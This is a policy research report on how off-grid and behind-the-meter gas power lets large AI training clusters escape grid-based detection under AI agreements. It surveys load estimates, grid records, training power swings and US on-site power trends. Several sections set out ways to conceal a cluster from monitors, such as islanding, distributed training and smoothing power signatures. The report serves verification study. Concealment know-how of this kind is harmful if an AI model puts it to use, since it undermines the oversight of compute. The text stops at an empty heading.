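# Off-grid and behind-the-meter power and the detection of large AI clusters

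## How does electricity use reveal an AI cluster?

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized computer chips that work together, in one building or on one campus, to train or run artificial intelligence models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The biggest clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips and draw as much electricity as a large city. A customer that size normally buys power from the public grid, which creates paperwork, construction and measurements that outsiders may be able to examine. Researchers who study how governments could enforce limits on AI have proposed using these to find clusters and estimate their size, an approach called grid-based detection in this report.

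Detecting AI clusters by their electricity use works only if they draw power from the grid. Many new data centers generate power on site, mostly from natural gas, and some have no grid connection at all. An undeclared cluster (one its operator has not reported to the body entitled to know about it) could then run without leaving any record of its electricity use outside the site. The ordinary case, in which a cluster uses grid power, provides a baseline for judging how much on-site generation conceals.

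*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to check whether a country is complying with an AI agreement. Monitors could work passively, with grid data obtained through espionage, or actively, with devices that measure activity on the grid. They could then use the amount of energy reaching a data center to estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) its chips carry out, and compare the result with the agreement's limit. Economists have similarly compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration. Wasil and colleagues accept that the estimates would be coarse and perhaps useful only for detecting large violations. One way they list to evade monitoring is to put the data center inside a power plant.

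### From chips to megawatts

A given model of chip can perform only a limited number of operations per unit of electricity, so doing ten times as much computing in the same time takes about ten times as many chips of that model and ten times as much power. Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Operators can buy more efficient chips, but they can't run the ones they have at full speed on less electricity.

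This report uses as its reference a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the NVIDIA GPU on which companies trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA lists the H100's maximum power as 700 watts, so the GPUs alone draw up to 70 megawatts (MW). They sit eight to a server, alongside ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, estimate that this extra equipment draws about 575 watts per GPU. That makes 1,275 watts per GPU, which matches the maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts that NVIDIA gives for its eight-GPU server. The cluster needs 12,500 such servers, which draw up to 127.5 MW. Storage, network switches and other machines add roughly 10%, for a total of about 140 MW. Patel and Nishball's total is about 150 MW, five times what they list for El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at a US national laboratory. Teague, Rajmohan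 and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, also use 70 and 150 MW, but they take the larger number from Patel and Nishball, so it is not an independent check.

Real servers draw less than their rated maximum. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for an eight-H100 server training models, 18% below its rating. At that level, the reference cluster's 12,500 servers need 105 MW. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center whose planners set aside 300 kilowatts for cooling and other mechanical systems for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment. Adding the extra 10% for other machines and Meta's allowance for cooling brings the cluster's total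 to about 128 MW using the measured server power, or about 156 MW using the rated power.

130 to 150 MW is a fair range, and this report assumes 150 MW for the reference cluster. Some estimates are higher; Patel and Nishball's figure of 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, for example, averages 181 MW, which would require the cluster to run at full power all year and use a fifth more for cooling and losses. If the reference cluster generates its own electricity, it uses simple-cycle gas turbines, which turn 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity and vent their hot exhaust without using it to generate more.

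Estimating the number of chips from a site's megawatts is much less certain. The Meta data center that Ardestani and colleagues describe is also a 150 MW site, but it holds 83,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips, which they report deliver twice the H100's performance per watt. The same electricity could therefore support 100,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) or about 200,000. Operators also adjust the power of each chip. Meta's planners found that they got the most computing from a fixed power supply by capping each chip at 80% of its maximum power and installing more chips.

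The amount of computing a cluster does also depends on its numerical precision. By Patel and Nishball's figures, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would complete about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6 × 10²⁶ in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. Together, the two uncertainties mean that a monitor who knew a site's energy use exactly could still be wrong about its computing by a factor of three or more. Such an estimate is good enough to tell a giant cluster from a modest one, but not to show that a developer stayed just under a legal threshold.

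### What a grid connection leaves behind

To connect a large load to the grid, a developer files an interconnection request, which creates a dated record of the site and its size years before the first chip runs. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews this process, in which the grid operator compares the site's peak demand with the spare capacity of nearby lines and substations, then agrees on a connection plan with the developer. The paper puts the time from planning to connection at two and a half years in Dallas, seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam or Tokyo.

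The queues also contain speculative requests, so a request on its own is weak evidence that anyone will build. Operators in Texas, Germany and Britain now give priority to developers who can show they are ready, and many screen for duplicate applications. Both practices should make the files more useful to a monitor with access to them.

A developer who goes ahead contracts with the utility for a set capacity. The site then needs transformers, a substation and high-voltage lines, which for a 150 MW site are large, slow to obtain and hard to disguise. Once the site is running, meters record its electricity use. Utilities compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Some readings are public. Song and colleagues use a half-hourly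 profile of a single data center from UK Power Networks, a British network company. The company normalizes the data, so the profile shows how the load varies over time but not its size in megawatts.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that a monitor would look in electricity records for a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. AI training fits this pattern better than most computing does. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that AI training uses on average more than 80% of the equipment's maximum power, compared with 50 to 60% for cloud computing.

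Many other customers also fit it. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals and university campuses all run around the clock. Cryptocurrency mines are probably the hardest to tell apart from AI clusters, because they are also buildings full of chips running at full power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Individual sites go up to 500 MW, so the reference cluster is well within the range.

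Their conclusion that the size of a load can't identify a facility as AI concerns sites of about 10 MW. Fewer facilities draw 150 MW, and many of those, such as aluminum smelters, are already known and easy to rule out. A new 150 MW load with no obvious owner is a good reason to look closer, though the load alone doesn't show what is inside the building.

### The power swings of a training run

Readings taken every few minutes miss much of the variation in a cluster's power use. Choukse and colleagues explain that all the GPUs work in lockstep during training. Each one processes its share of the data at close to maximum power, then waits while the group combines its results, and its power can fall nearly to the idle level until the cycle repeats. Because all the GPUs pause at the same time, the dips add up across the cluster instead of averaging out.

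Pausing to save progress and starting or stopping the whole job have the same effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training its Llama 3 models, reports fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" across the data center. The largest run used about 16,000 H100s. Together with their servers, these have a rated maximum power of about 21 MW, so the phrase is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

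Larger clusters have larger swings in power draw. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) models an H100 that drops from 700 watts to about 100 watts in each cycle, which repeats every one to ten seconds. With power supply losses included, the draw from the grid changes by 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. This would be 44% of the reference cluster's total load. Shannon Miller, head of the microgrid company Mainspring Energy, which sells to data centers with this problem, gave Fortune (2026) a similar proportion, saying that half the load of a gigawatt data center can flicker on and off every few seconds.

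Swings in power draw come closer than any other electrical trace to identifying AI training, but their size and speed alone are not enough. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes an official at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, who compared AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps". The regular rhythm of the swings is a better clue. A training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, and Choukse and colleagues measured most of the fluctuation at between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. A steel furnace's power draw is more erratic, and the machines in a cryptocurrency mine don't need to pause together.

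A monitor would struggle to use these power swings in practice. A 15-minute meter reading averages away a swing that lasts five seconds, so the monitor would need instruments near the site that take several readings a second. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) points out that power use may also swing less at a cluster that answers users' requests instead of training models, because fewer of its servers work in step.

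Operators also have their own reasons to remove the swings, since oscillations at these frequencies can damage turbine shafts and disrupt long transmission lines. Utilities therefore limit how quickly a load can change. Song and colleagues report that the grid operator in Alberta allows a large load to change by at most 10 MW per minute, and the Danish operator by at most 60 MW per minute. At the Alberta rate, a single 66.7 MW swing would have to be spread over almost seven minutes.

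Choukse and colleagues tested several ways to smooth out power swings. Their program Firefly gives the GPUs filler calculations whenever activity drops, which keeps power up but wastes some energy and reduces speed somewhat. Settings on the chip can enforce a minimum power level and make power rise and fall gradually, and batteries in the racks can absorb the remaining swings. These methods aren't meant to hide a cluster, but one that meets a strict utility's limits may have little rhythm left in its power use to detect.

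### Behind the meter and off the grid

Behind-the-meter power is generated on the customer's side of the utility meter, at a site that may or may not also have a grid connection. An off-grid, or islanded, site either has no electrical connection to the public grid or runs with that connection switched off. People often use the two terms loosely, but the difference matters a great deal for detection.

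Some sites stay connected to the grid and generate part of their own power. The meter then records only the difference between what the site uses and what it generates. If the reference cluster had 100 MW of turbines running, its meter would show 50 MW. Batteries can have the same effect. In an example from Song and colleagues, a data center discharges its batteries in the evening, and the load at its grid connection falls while the computers keep running as before.

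The grid operator may still know about the plant, because rules that require or encourage on-site generation put it in the customer's connection file. Since December 2025, EirGrid, the Irish grid operator, has required data centers of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more to provide generation on site or nearby. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, has planned a faster connection process for customers that supply their own power.

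Other sites run off-grid until their connection arrives, on what the industry calls bridge power, because grid work takes longer than construction. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, and the grid work 5 to 10 years. A developer who starts both at once could have a finished building without grid power for two to more than eight years. During that time, the interconnection request is on file and a substation may be under construction, but the utility has no meter readings and no record of when computing starts.

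A site that never connects, and never asks to, creates none of these traces.

| Grid trace | Connected, with part of its power made on site | Islanded until the connection arrives | Never connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Yes, possibly for less than the full load | Yes | No |
| Utility contract | Yes, for the power bought from the grid | Often, for future service | No |
| Substation and lines | Yes, possibly smaller | Planned or under construction | No |
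| Meter data | Net load only | None until connection | No |
| High, flat load | Reduced or reshaped | None until connection | No |
| Training swings | Yes, unless batteries or generators absorb them | None until connection | No |

An off-grid site's own generators have to handle the swings in its power use, without a large network to soften them. The operator therefore has even more reason to install batteries or smoothing software.

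Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale" because an operator can generate power off-grid. That is true of utility records, but an off-grid power plant still needs fuel, gives off heat and exhaust, and in many places can't legally run without a permit.

### Who is looking

The effect of losing grid records depends on who is monitoring. A domestic regulator, or a researcher working from public documents, can read planning files and permit applications, and a regulator may also have the power to demand utility data. The company being monitored usually builds its own power plant because connecting to the grid is slow, not because it wants to hide, and it still has to deal with local authorities, suppliers and neighbors.

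A foreign state checking on a rival has none of this access. It depends on national technical means, such as satellite imagery, which it can use without the other side's consent. Wasil and colleagues include electricity data among these means, assuming that spies can obtain it from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, write that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, which limits its use against an adversary. Their view is more convincing for routine monitoring, because a government that wants to conceal a cluster can usually order its utilities to withhold or falsify the figures. Espionage might succeed in a particular case, but the parties to an agreement can't rely on it.

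When a cluster goes off-grid, a domestic monitor loses more evidence than a foreign state does, because the domestic monitor had access to utility records. The only evidence the foreign state reliably loses is satellite imagery of the substation and power lines.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider detection in a foreign country, where the likely violator is a well-resourced government. They prefer tracking AI chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers. They expect covert sites to be hard to detect, and they note that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one. Distributed training weakens grid-based detection even when every site is connected to the grid, since ten 15 MW loads in different places attract far less attention than a single 150 MW load.

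## How common is on-site power at AI data centers?

On-site power is much more common in plans than in practice. By November 2026, developers had announced well over 100 gigawatts (GW) of gas plants for US data centers, but at most about 5 GW was running. Most data centers therefore still buy grid power and leave the records that come with it, although some of the largest AI clusters do not.

### Who counts, and what they count

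*Bypassing the Grid*, published in February 2026 by the market research firm Cleanview, covers US data centers that plan to generate their own power, whatever the fuel. Cleanview, run by Michael Thomas, works from permits, company filings and press releases, and checks satellite images for signs of construction. Thomas updated the report's count in a second edition in June.

BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm, counts only gas plants, but does so worldwide, using permits, news reports and company announcements. Its totals appear in Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026), Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (August 2026), and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

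Two other groups use different criteria. Martos (2026), who manages a database of power plants at the research group Global Energy Monitor, counts gas plants of 50 MW or more whose main customer is a data center. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, counts only binding equipment orders for AI sites, not announcements.

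The most widely quoted recent total comes from MIT Technology Review's *Data centers are getting their own natural gas power plants* (November 24). According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026), the article's figures for plants already running come from Cleanview, which is probably the source of the total too.

| Date (2026) | Source | What the total covers | Number | Capacity |
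|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | US sites planning their own power | 46 sites | 56 GW |
| March | Bloomberg Law | Planned gas power worldwide | 115 projects | 114 GW |
| June | Thomas | US sites planning or using their own power | 59 sites | About 90 GW |
| August | Day and Chediak | Proposed US gas plants | 99 plants | 126 GW |
| August | Martos | US gas plants mainly for data centers, not yet running | Not given | 189 GW |
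| September | Holbrook and colleagues | Binding equipment orders for AI sites | Not given | 75 GW |
| October | Newsroom America | Announced US gas plants | Over 100 plants | Over 115 GW |
| November | EconoTimes | Announced US gas plants | Not given | 165 GW |
| November | Cleanview | US plants, from announced to running | 116 plants | 127 GW |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Martos's total is 63 GW higher than BloombergNEF's for the same month, at least partly because she includes plants that are dedicated to a data center but not behind its meter. SemiAnalysis has the lowest recent total because it counts binding orders, which cost money, unlike announcements. Its total is also the only one limited to AI.

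The estimates also depend on when they were made. BloombergNEF's US figure rose by 39 GW between August and November. Cleanview's estimate of the on-site share fell from about 30% of all planned US data center capacity in February to just over 25% in June. On-site plans grew by about 60% in those four months, but plans for grid-connected data centers grew faster.

### How much is running

In June, according to Thomas, 60% of the 90 GW existed only as announcements or early plans. Another 36% had permits, 1.2% was under construction, and 2.2%, or about 2 GW, was running. All the running capacity was at four sites. Colossus 1 and 2, xAI's data centers in the Memphis area, had 1,498 MW of turbines between them. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had 360 MW, and the developer Vantage had 132 MW at a data center in Sterling, Virginia.

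Many of the planned projects will probably not be built. In July, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) gave a target date for only 56% of the announced capacity. Martos found that more than half of the proposals tied to data centers did not name an equipment maker. Two of the biggest projects, Fermi America's in Texas (up to 17 GW) and Joule Capital Partners' in Utah (12 GW), had no tenant in mid-2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images showed no noticeable work at Fermi's site for months, although the company's website described it as under construction.

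Even a permit is weak evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer of a proposed 560 MW plant in Texas paid a $900 fee and received a standard permit in less than four weeks.

The plants that did get built came online faster than Thomas expected. In June he forecast that 2.8 to 3.2 GW would be running by the end of 2026. By October 21, Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that running capacity had nearly doubled, which implies almost 4 GW, and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. A month later, MIT Technology Review reported 4.9 GW running and 15.8 GW under construction.

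The 15.8 GW probably counts whole projects, including some where no generators have arrived. Thomas's June report gives both kinds of figure, with 1.1 GW of power plants under construction and 7.8 GW at sites where work on the data center had begun. Four times 1.1 GW is 4.4 GW, close to the 4.3 GW that Cleanview listed as under construction in late November for the five largest equipment makers. Those makers had only 2.7 GW running, so the 4.9 GW may also include units that hadn't started. Running capacity was probably between 3 and 5 GW, at or above the forecast.

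One of the new plants is at the Novva data center in West Jordan, Utah, where an August satellite image shows four finished blocks of gas engines. Others are late. Thomas expected Meta's two Socrates plants in Ohio to be in service by the third quarter, but Cleanview still showed one of them as under construction in November.

These totals are nameplate capacity, the most the generators could produce together, and a site's actual load is much smaller. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to supply about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026, enough for roughly 2 million H100s. Developers install extra generators because an islanded site cannot draw on the grid when a unit fails or needs maintenance. OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Texas will have 2.58 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment, and Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New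 Mexico, will have 2.45 GW of fuel cells for 1.3 GW. At those ratios, the reference cluster, whose computing equipment accounts for about 140 MW of its 150 MW load, would have about 260 MW of generators. A monitor who assumed that the cluster's load equaled its generating capacity would overestimate the load by more than two-thirds.

The mix of grid and on-site power already varies by place. In April 2026, the Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) reported 2,600 MW of data center capacity under construction in Utah, of which 1,700 MW was behind the meter or off-grid. Nationally, BloombergNEF estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. If that rate doesn't improve, the country will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the firm's main forecast for data centers. Thomas projected 5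 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, and the lower figure now looks too low.

### Why developers build their own plants

The main reason is the long wait for a grid connection. The seven-year wait in Virginia dates back to at least August 2024, when Bloomberg reported it, according to *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, 2026). In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped signing agreements with new data centers from March 2023 until July 2025, according to Thomas. Requests from large customers in the Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW by November 2025.

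Waiting is expensive because it delays revenue, which Thomas estimates at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt each year for an AI data center, or $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion for a site the size of the reference cluster. His example is a contract under which Microsoft pays Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year.

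A power plant costs little compared with the revenue a data center earns. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that one for an islanded site with 1 GW of computing equipment would cost about $5 billion, or five to six months of revenue at Thomas's rates. Their revenue estimate is far higher, up to $100 billion per gigawatt per year, because they count what an AI company could earn by selling its models' output, while Thomas counts only the data center's rent. SemiAnalysis sells data to this industry and has long been optimistic about on-site power, but its conclusion would hold even if revenue were much lower.

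Musfika Mishi of BloombergNEF likewise told MIT Technology Review that speed was the biggest motive for on-site power. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks fast access to power above its price, land, and access to the best chips. xAI set the example in 2024, when it used rented mobile generators to start its first Memphis cluster about four months after site work began.

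### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

A utility building a gas plant to run around the clock would usually choose heavy-duty turbines of around 400 MW and use their exhaust heat to generate more electricity. Some buyers now have to wait until the early 2030s for these turbines, and Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use them.

Most of the early projects used smaller turbines, many adapted from jet engines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, mounts a 35 MW model on a trailer and says it can install one in 14 days. Five of these could power the reference cluster, not counting spares.

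Reciprocating engines are piston engines that each drive a generator. They are less efficient than the best turbines but easier to get. Each produces about 0.5 to 20 MW, so a large site needs dozens or hundreds. Martos reports that planned engine capacity for US data centers more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 GW, nearly a quarter of all the gas power planned for those data centers. Holbrook and colleagues saw the same shift in equipment orders. They explain that AI developers compete with utilities for turbines, but utilities have little interest in engines.

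In Cleanview's November figures for the five largest makers, engines make up 22% of running capacity and 42% of capacity under construction.

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, accounted for 14% of the equipment that Thomas could identify in June. Its fuel cells emit roughly 92% less NOx (the smog-forming nitrogen oxides) than turbines, which is why Project Jupiter and Nebius switched to them after trouble with permits. Fuel cells are also likely to be harder than turbines to detect by their exhaust.

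Most of these generators are paired with batteries that absorb swings in the cluster's power use. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries in response. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for data centers, said in July that its customers' battery capacity averages half their gas capacity.

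A site running only on solar panels and batteries would need no fuel and give off no exhaust. A site in Sparks, Nevada, runs on solar panels and batteries, but it has just 12 MW of panels and uses the grid as backup. Supplying a cluster ten times that size around the clock would take a great deal of land, and the panels would be easy to see in satellite images.

### Bridge power and permanent islands

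The public totals don't separate bridge power from plants at sites that will never connect to the grid, so any estimate of bridge power's share would be a guess. Holbrook and colleagues describe bridge power as the most popular approach, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes many of the planned US plants as temporary. Vantage's site in Virginia, for example, has run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the local utility couldn't connect it for many years. Vantage still plans to connect the site to the grid.

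Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run off-grid for its first five years, powered by 813 small generators with a combined capacity of 366 MW. Thomas expects the local utility to seek approval to connect them afterward.

Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, is harder to classify. The energy company Williams is building an islanded 350 MW plant there under a 10-year contract. But the site is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and in January 2025 Meta told local officials that it would pay for substations and transmission lines to serve the data center. Thomas concludes that the site will eventually connect to the grid. If he is right, a monitor could find grid paperwork even for a site that its builder describes as islanded.

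Joule's Utah campus is the clearest case of a site with no plans to connect to the grid. Its buildings won't be ready until 2027, and the company intends to generate up to 12 GW there by 2032. The 2 GW first phase of the Monarch campus in West Virginia is also due to run fully off-grid, and Microsoft has signed up for most of that phase.

Developers can change their plans for on-site power. BloombergNEF warns that a plant built to supply power until the grid connection arrives may be cheap enough to keep running afterward. Some operators of islanded sites plan to add a grid connection later as a backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that expect to be up 99% or 99.9% of the time on their own power and hope to cut the remaining downtime to a tenth once connected.

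Developers expect about a third of data centers to use only on-site power in 2030, according to a survey described in everything PE's *Bloom Report Signals Shift to On-Site Power for AI Data Centers*. Bloom Energy, which sells on-site power equipment, carried out the survey, so the figure is probably high.

### Outside the United States

Almost all the evidence concerns the United States. Of the 181 GW of gas power that BloombergNEF tracked worldwide in November, only 16 GW was outside the country. Part of the reason may be that developers elsewhere have less need for on-site power. BloombergNEF notes that in some emerging markets developers can get a grid connection relatively quickly, often with electricity from coal.

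Evidence on China is limited. Martos counts 24 GW of gas plants under construction there, less than half the US figure of 52 GW, but she doesn't give the share meant for data centers. A count of gas plants would also miss a data center with its own coal plant. The Gulf states have plenty of gas, which would make on-site power easy to fuel, but the published totals don't list them separately.

BloombergNEF's low foreign numbers are hard to interpret because its count relies on permits, news reports and company announcements. That method works well in Texas but badly in a country that publishes little about its power plants. The totals therefore don't establish that off-grid clusters are rare in the places a foreign monitor would most want to check.

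### Speed, not secrecy

American developers don't appear to be going off-grid to hide. They announce their projects, often as the largest of their kind, because they need tenants and lenders. Nearly all the known sites are public for this reason, but the trackers' methods exaggerate the pattern because trackers would be unlikely to list a site that left no documents.

Developers often conceal who owns a site. According to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, they work through obscure holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as they can. Day and Chediak report that it took Cleanview until August 2026 to identify Amazon as the developer of an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, Texas, that will have one of the country's largest gas plants. Thomas notes that the Novva plant in Utah, one of the largest on-site plants now running, started up with almost no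 media attention.

The demand for speed can also reduce what the public sees. A 2025 Ohio law created a 45-day approval process for behind-the-meter plants, with no public notice, no hearing and no duty to consult local officials.

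## Which energy records does an off-grid cluster escape?

An off-grid cluster in the United States escapes almost every record that tracks electricity. Most of these records come from utilities and grid operators, and the main federal survey of power plants covers only grid-connected plants. Records of land, taxes, financing and construction remain, because the rules that require them don't depend on where a site gets its power.

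Grid-connected data centers don't publish much about their electricity use either. In *Information Is Power*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov (2026) explains that operators tell the utility their peak demand when they apply for a connection, but have no standard duty to report what each site then uses. Most of the largest companies publish a single company-wide total, so Amazon's figure could combine data centers with warehouses and grocery stores. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major AI data center operators, which found that only Google disclosed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately.

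Most of the records an off-grid operator escapes are therefore held privately by utilities and grid operators. The main exception is the federal survey of power plants, which anyone can read.

### Grid operators, utilities and federal regulators

A site that never requests a grid connection doesn't appear in a grid operator's queue, and the newest grid records have the same limit. In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large power users in its 13 states. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that the plan would let PJM cut their power during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, has since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts (MW) or more to a large-load registry, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒,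 2026). The reference cluster is three times that size, but if it is islanded, it has no utility to report it.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has also proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW that take power at 100 kilovolts or more. In May it issued its highest level of alert about data centers. Maksimov reports that the first action it urged was to collect detailed information on these loads and make sure that transmission owners reflect it in their requirements for facilities connecting to the grid. Grid records are becoming more useful to a monitor, so a cluster that stays off the grid now avoids more scrutiny than it would have a few years ago.

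Utility filings can still mention an off-grid site if the utility has a role in it. For example, El Paso Electric worked with Meta to arrange the plant for Meta's off-grid data center in El Paso, according to Thomas. Anyone following the utility's business could learn of the site long before it connects to the grid. Joule has no plans to connect its Utah campus, so following a utility's business would not reveal it.

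FERC's own files are unlikely to reveal an off-grid cluster. Its authority covers interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. A plant that sells all its power to the data center next door does neither, so it normally has nothing to file.

### The federal survey of power plants

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, takes an annual census of the country's generators on Form EIA-860. Under the current instructions, operators report each plant's name, address and coordinates, the type and capacity of every generator, and the pipeline or gas company that supplies the plant. They must also report gas plants they expect to start within the next five years. The EIA publishes the data. A planned 260 MW gas plant with an unfamiliar owner and no obvious customer would be an excellent lead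 for someone searching for AI clusters.

An islanded plant doesn't have to appear in this census. Under the instructions, an existing plant must report only if it has at least 1 MW of capacity and the plant, or the facility it belongs to, is connected to the grid and can "draw power from or deliver power to the grid". A planned plant must report only if it will be connected. The EIA uses the same test for Form EIA-923, which collects each plant's output and fuel use.

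The gap is older than the AI boom. In 1990, the form covered only electric utilities, which it defined as organizations that generate or sell electricity "primarily for use by the public". By 2013, the EIA's instructions contained the test of size and grid connection that remains in the current version, approved until July 2029. The exclusion mattered little when the largest new customers all wanted grid power, but it now leaves out plants of several hundred megawatts.

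The wording does cover many behind-the-meter plants. The test applies to the whole facility, so a data center with a grid connection has to report its own generators even if it never sends power to the grid. The same should be true of a site that keeps its connection switched off, since it could still draw power.

Bridge power is harder to classify. The Vantage data center in Virginia, for example, is running on its own turbines until it can connect to the grid. On a literal reading of the survey's rules, its plant could have been reportable while Vantage was planning it, then fallen outside the survey when it started running without a connection. It would become reportable again once connected.

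The EIA's other electricity surveys don't fill the gap. Its *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* lists eight forms, including the two already described. The other six are mostly updates and short versions. The exceptions are Form EIA-861, for utilities and other power sellers, and Form EIA-930, for the organizations that balance supply and demand in each region. None of those respondents would have reason to know how much electricity an islanded cluster uses.

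Some plants that the census is meant to cover are missing from it. The EIA acknowledges that operators often omit backup generators above 1 MW or report them inconsistently. To find them, it created Form EIA-860S in early 2026, which it describes as an inventory of generators with state air permits. The Maine Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general objected that the agency had used an emergency procedure without first notifying the public. The inventory could also turn up islanded generators, because they burn fuel and may need air permits. But its purpose is to complete the list for Form EIA-860, which islanded plants don't have to fill in.

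In July 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also used the form's old wording to decide which plants belong in the Acid Rain Program, a federal emissions program for power plants. Several companies and states had asked about islanded plants, and one company was planning about 500 MW of gas turbines and engines to supply an adjacent data center. Szabo (2026) reasons in *Clarification of Acid Rain Program Regulatory Provisions Concerning Islanded Power Generation Facilities* that the program covers only generators that the 1990 form would have covered, which excludes a plant serving one private customer off the grid. The memo isn't a final ruling on any plant, and state rules may differ. A plant that later connects to the grid may have to join the program.

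### State laws that ease private power

States regulate most electricity sales to final customers, and several have made it easier for data centers to supply themselves. Ohio did so through House Bill 15, the law with the 45-day approval process. The state had a particular need for it. According to Thomas, state law bars the utility AEP Ohio from building power plants, and the utility's 2025 rates require data centers to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request. Under those rates, the reference cluster would pay for at least 127.5 MW even if it used much less.

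House Bill 15 removes the public notice and hearing, but developers still have to apply to the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state agency that approves power plants, so a monitor who checks the board's files can still find a project. Vantage, for example, has to refile its application there for a 1.3 GW plant in Millersport. But the monitor has less time, because a grid request can sit in a queue for years, while a plant under House Bill 15 could go from application to approval in less than seven weeks. The neighbors might not hear of the plant in that time, which makes local opponents less likely to draw attention to it. Such opposition is growing. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

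New Mexico's House Bill 93, passed in 2025, lets operators of microgrids (self-contained local power systems) avoid the renewable energy requirements of the state's Energy Transition Act, so a developer can run a large private system on gas alone. In Wyoming, some developers avoid the 18-month review under the state's Industrial Siting Act by building in existing industrial parks. The Wyoming practice matters more for detection than the New Mexico law, because the review would have produced a detailed public file.

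Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, lets the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 MW when the system is under stress. The reference cluster is twice that size. Thomas suggests that the law may have encouraged developers to generate power on site.

The law gives developers a good reason to own generators, but it is probably a secondary reason to go without a grid connection. At Thomas's estimate of data center revenue, a full day without power would cost the reference cluster $4 million to $5 million, and the cluster would lose any training progress since the last save. Waiting a year for a connection would cost hundreds of times as much. A developer worried about disconnection could also keep the grid connection and switch to its own generators when necessary, which would leave the interconnection request and the EIA filings in place.

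### Federal policy in 2026

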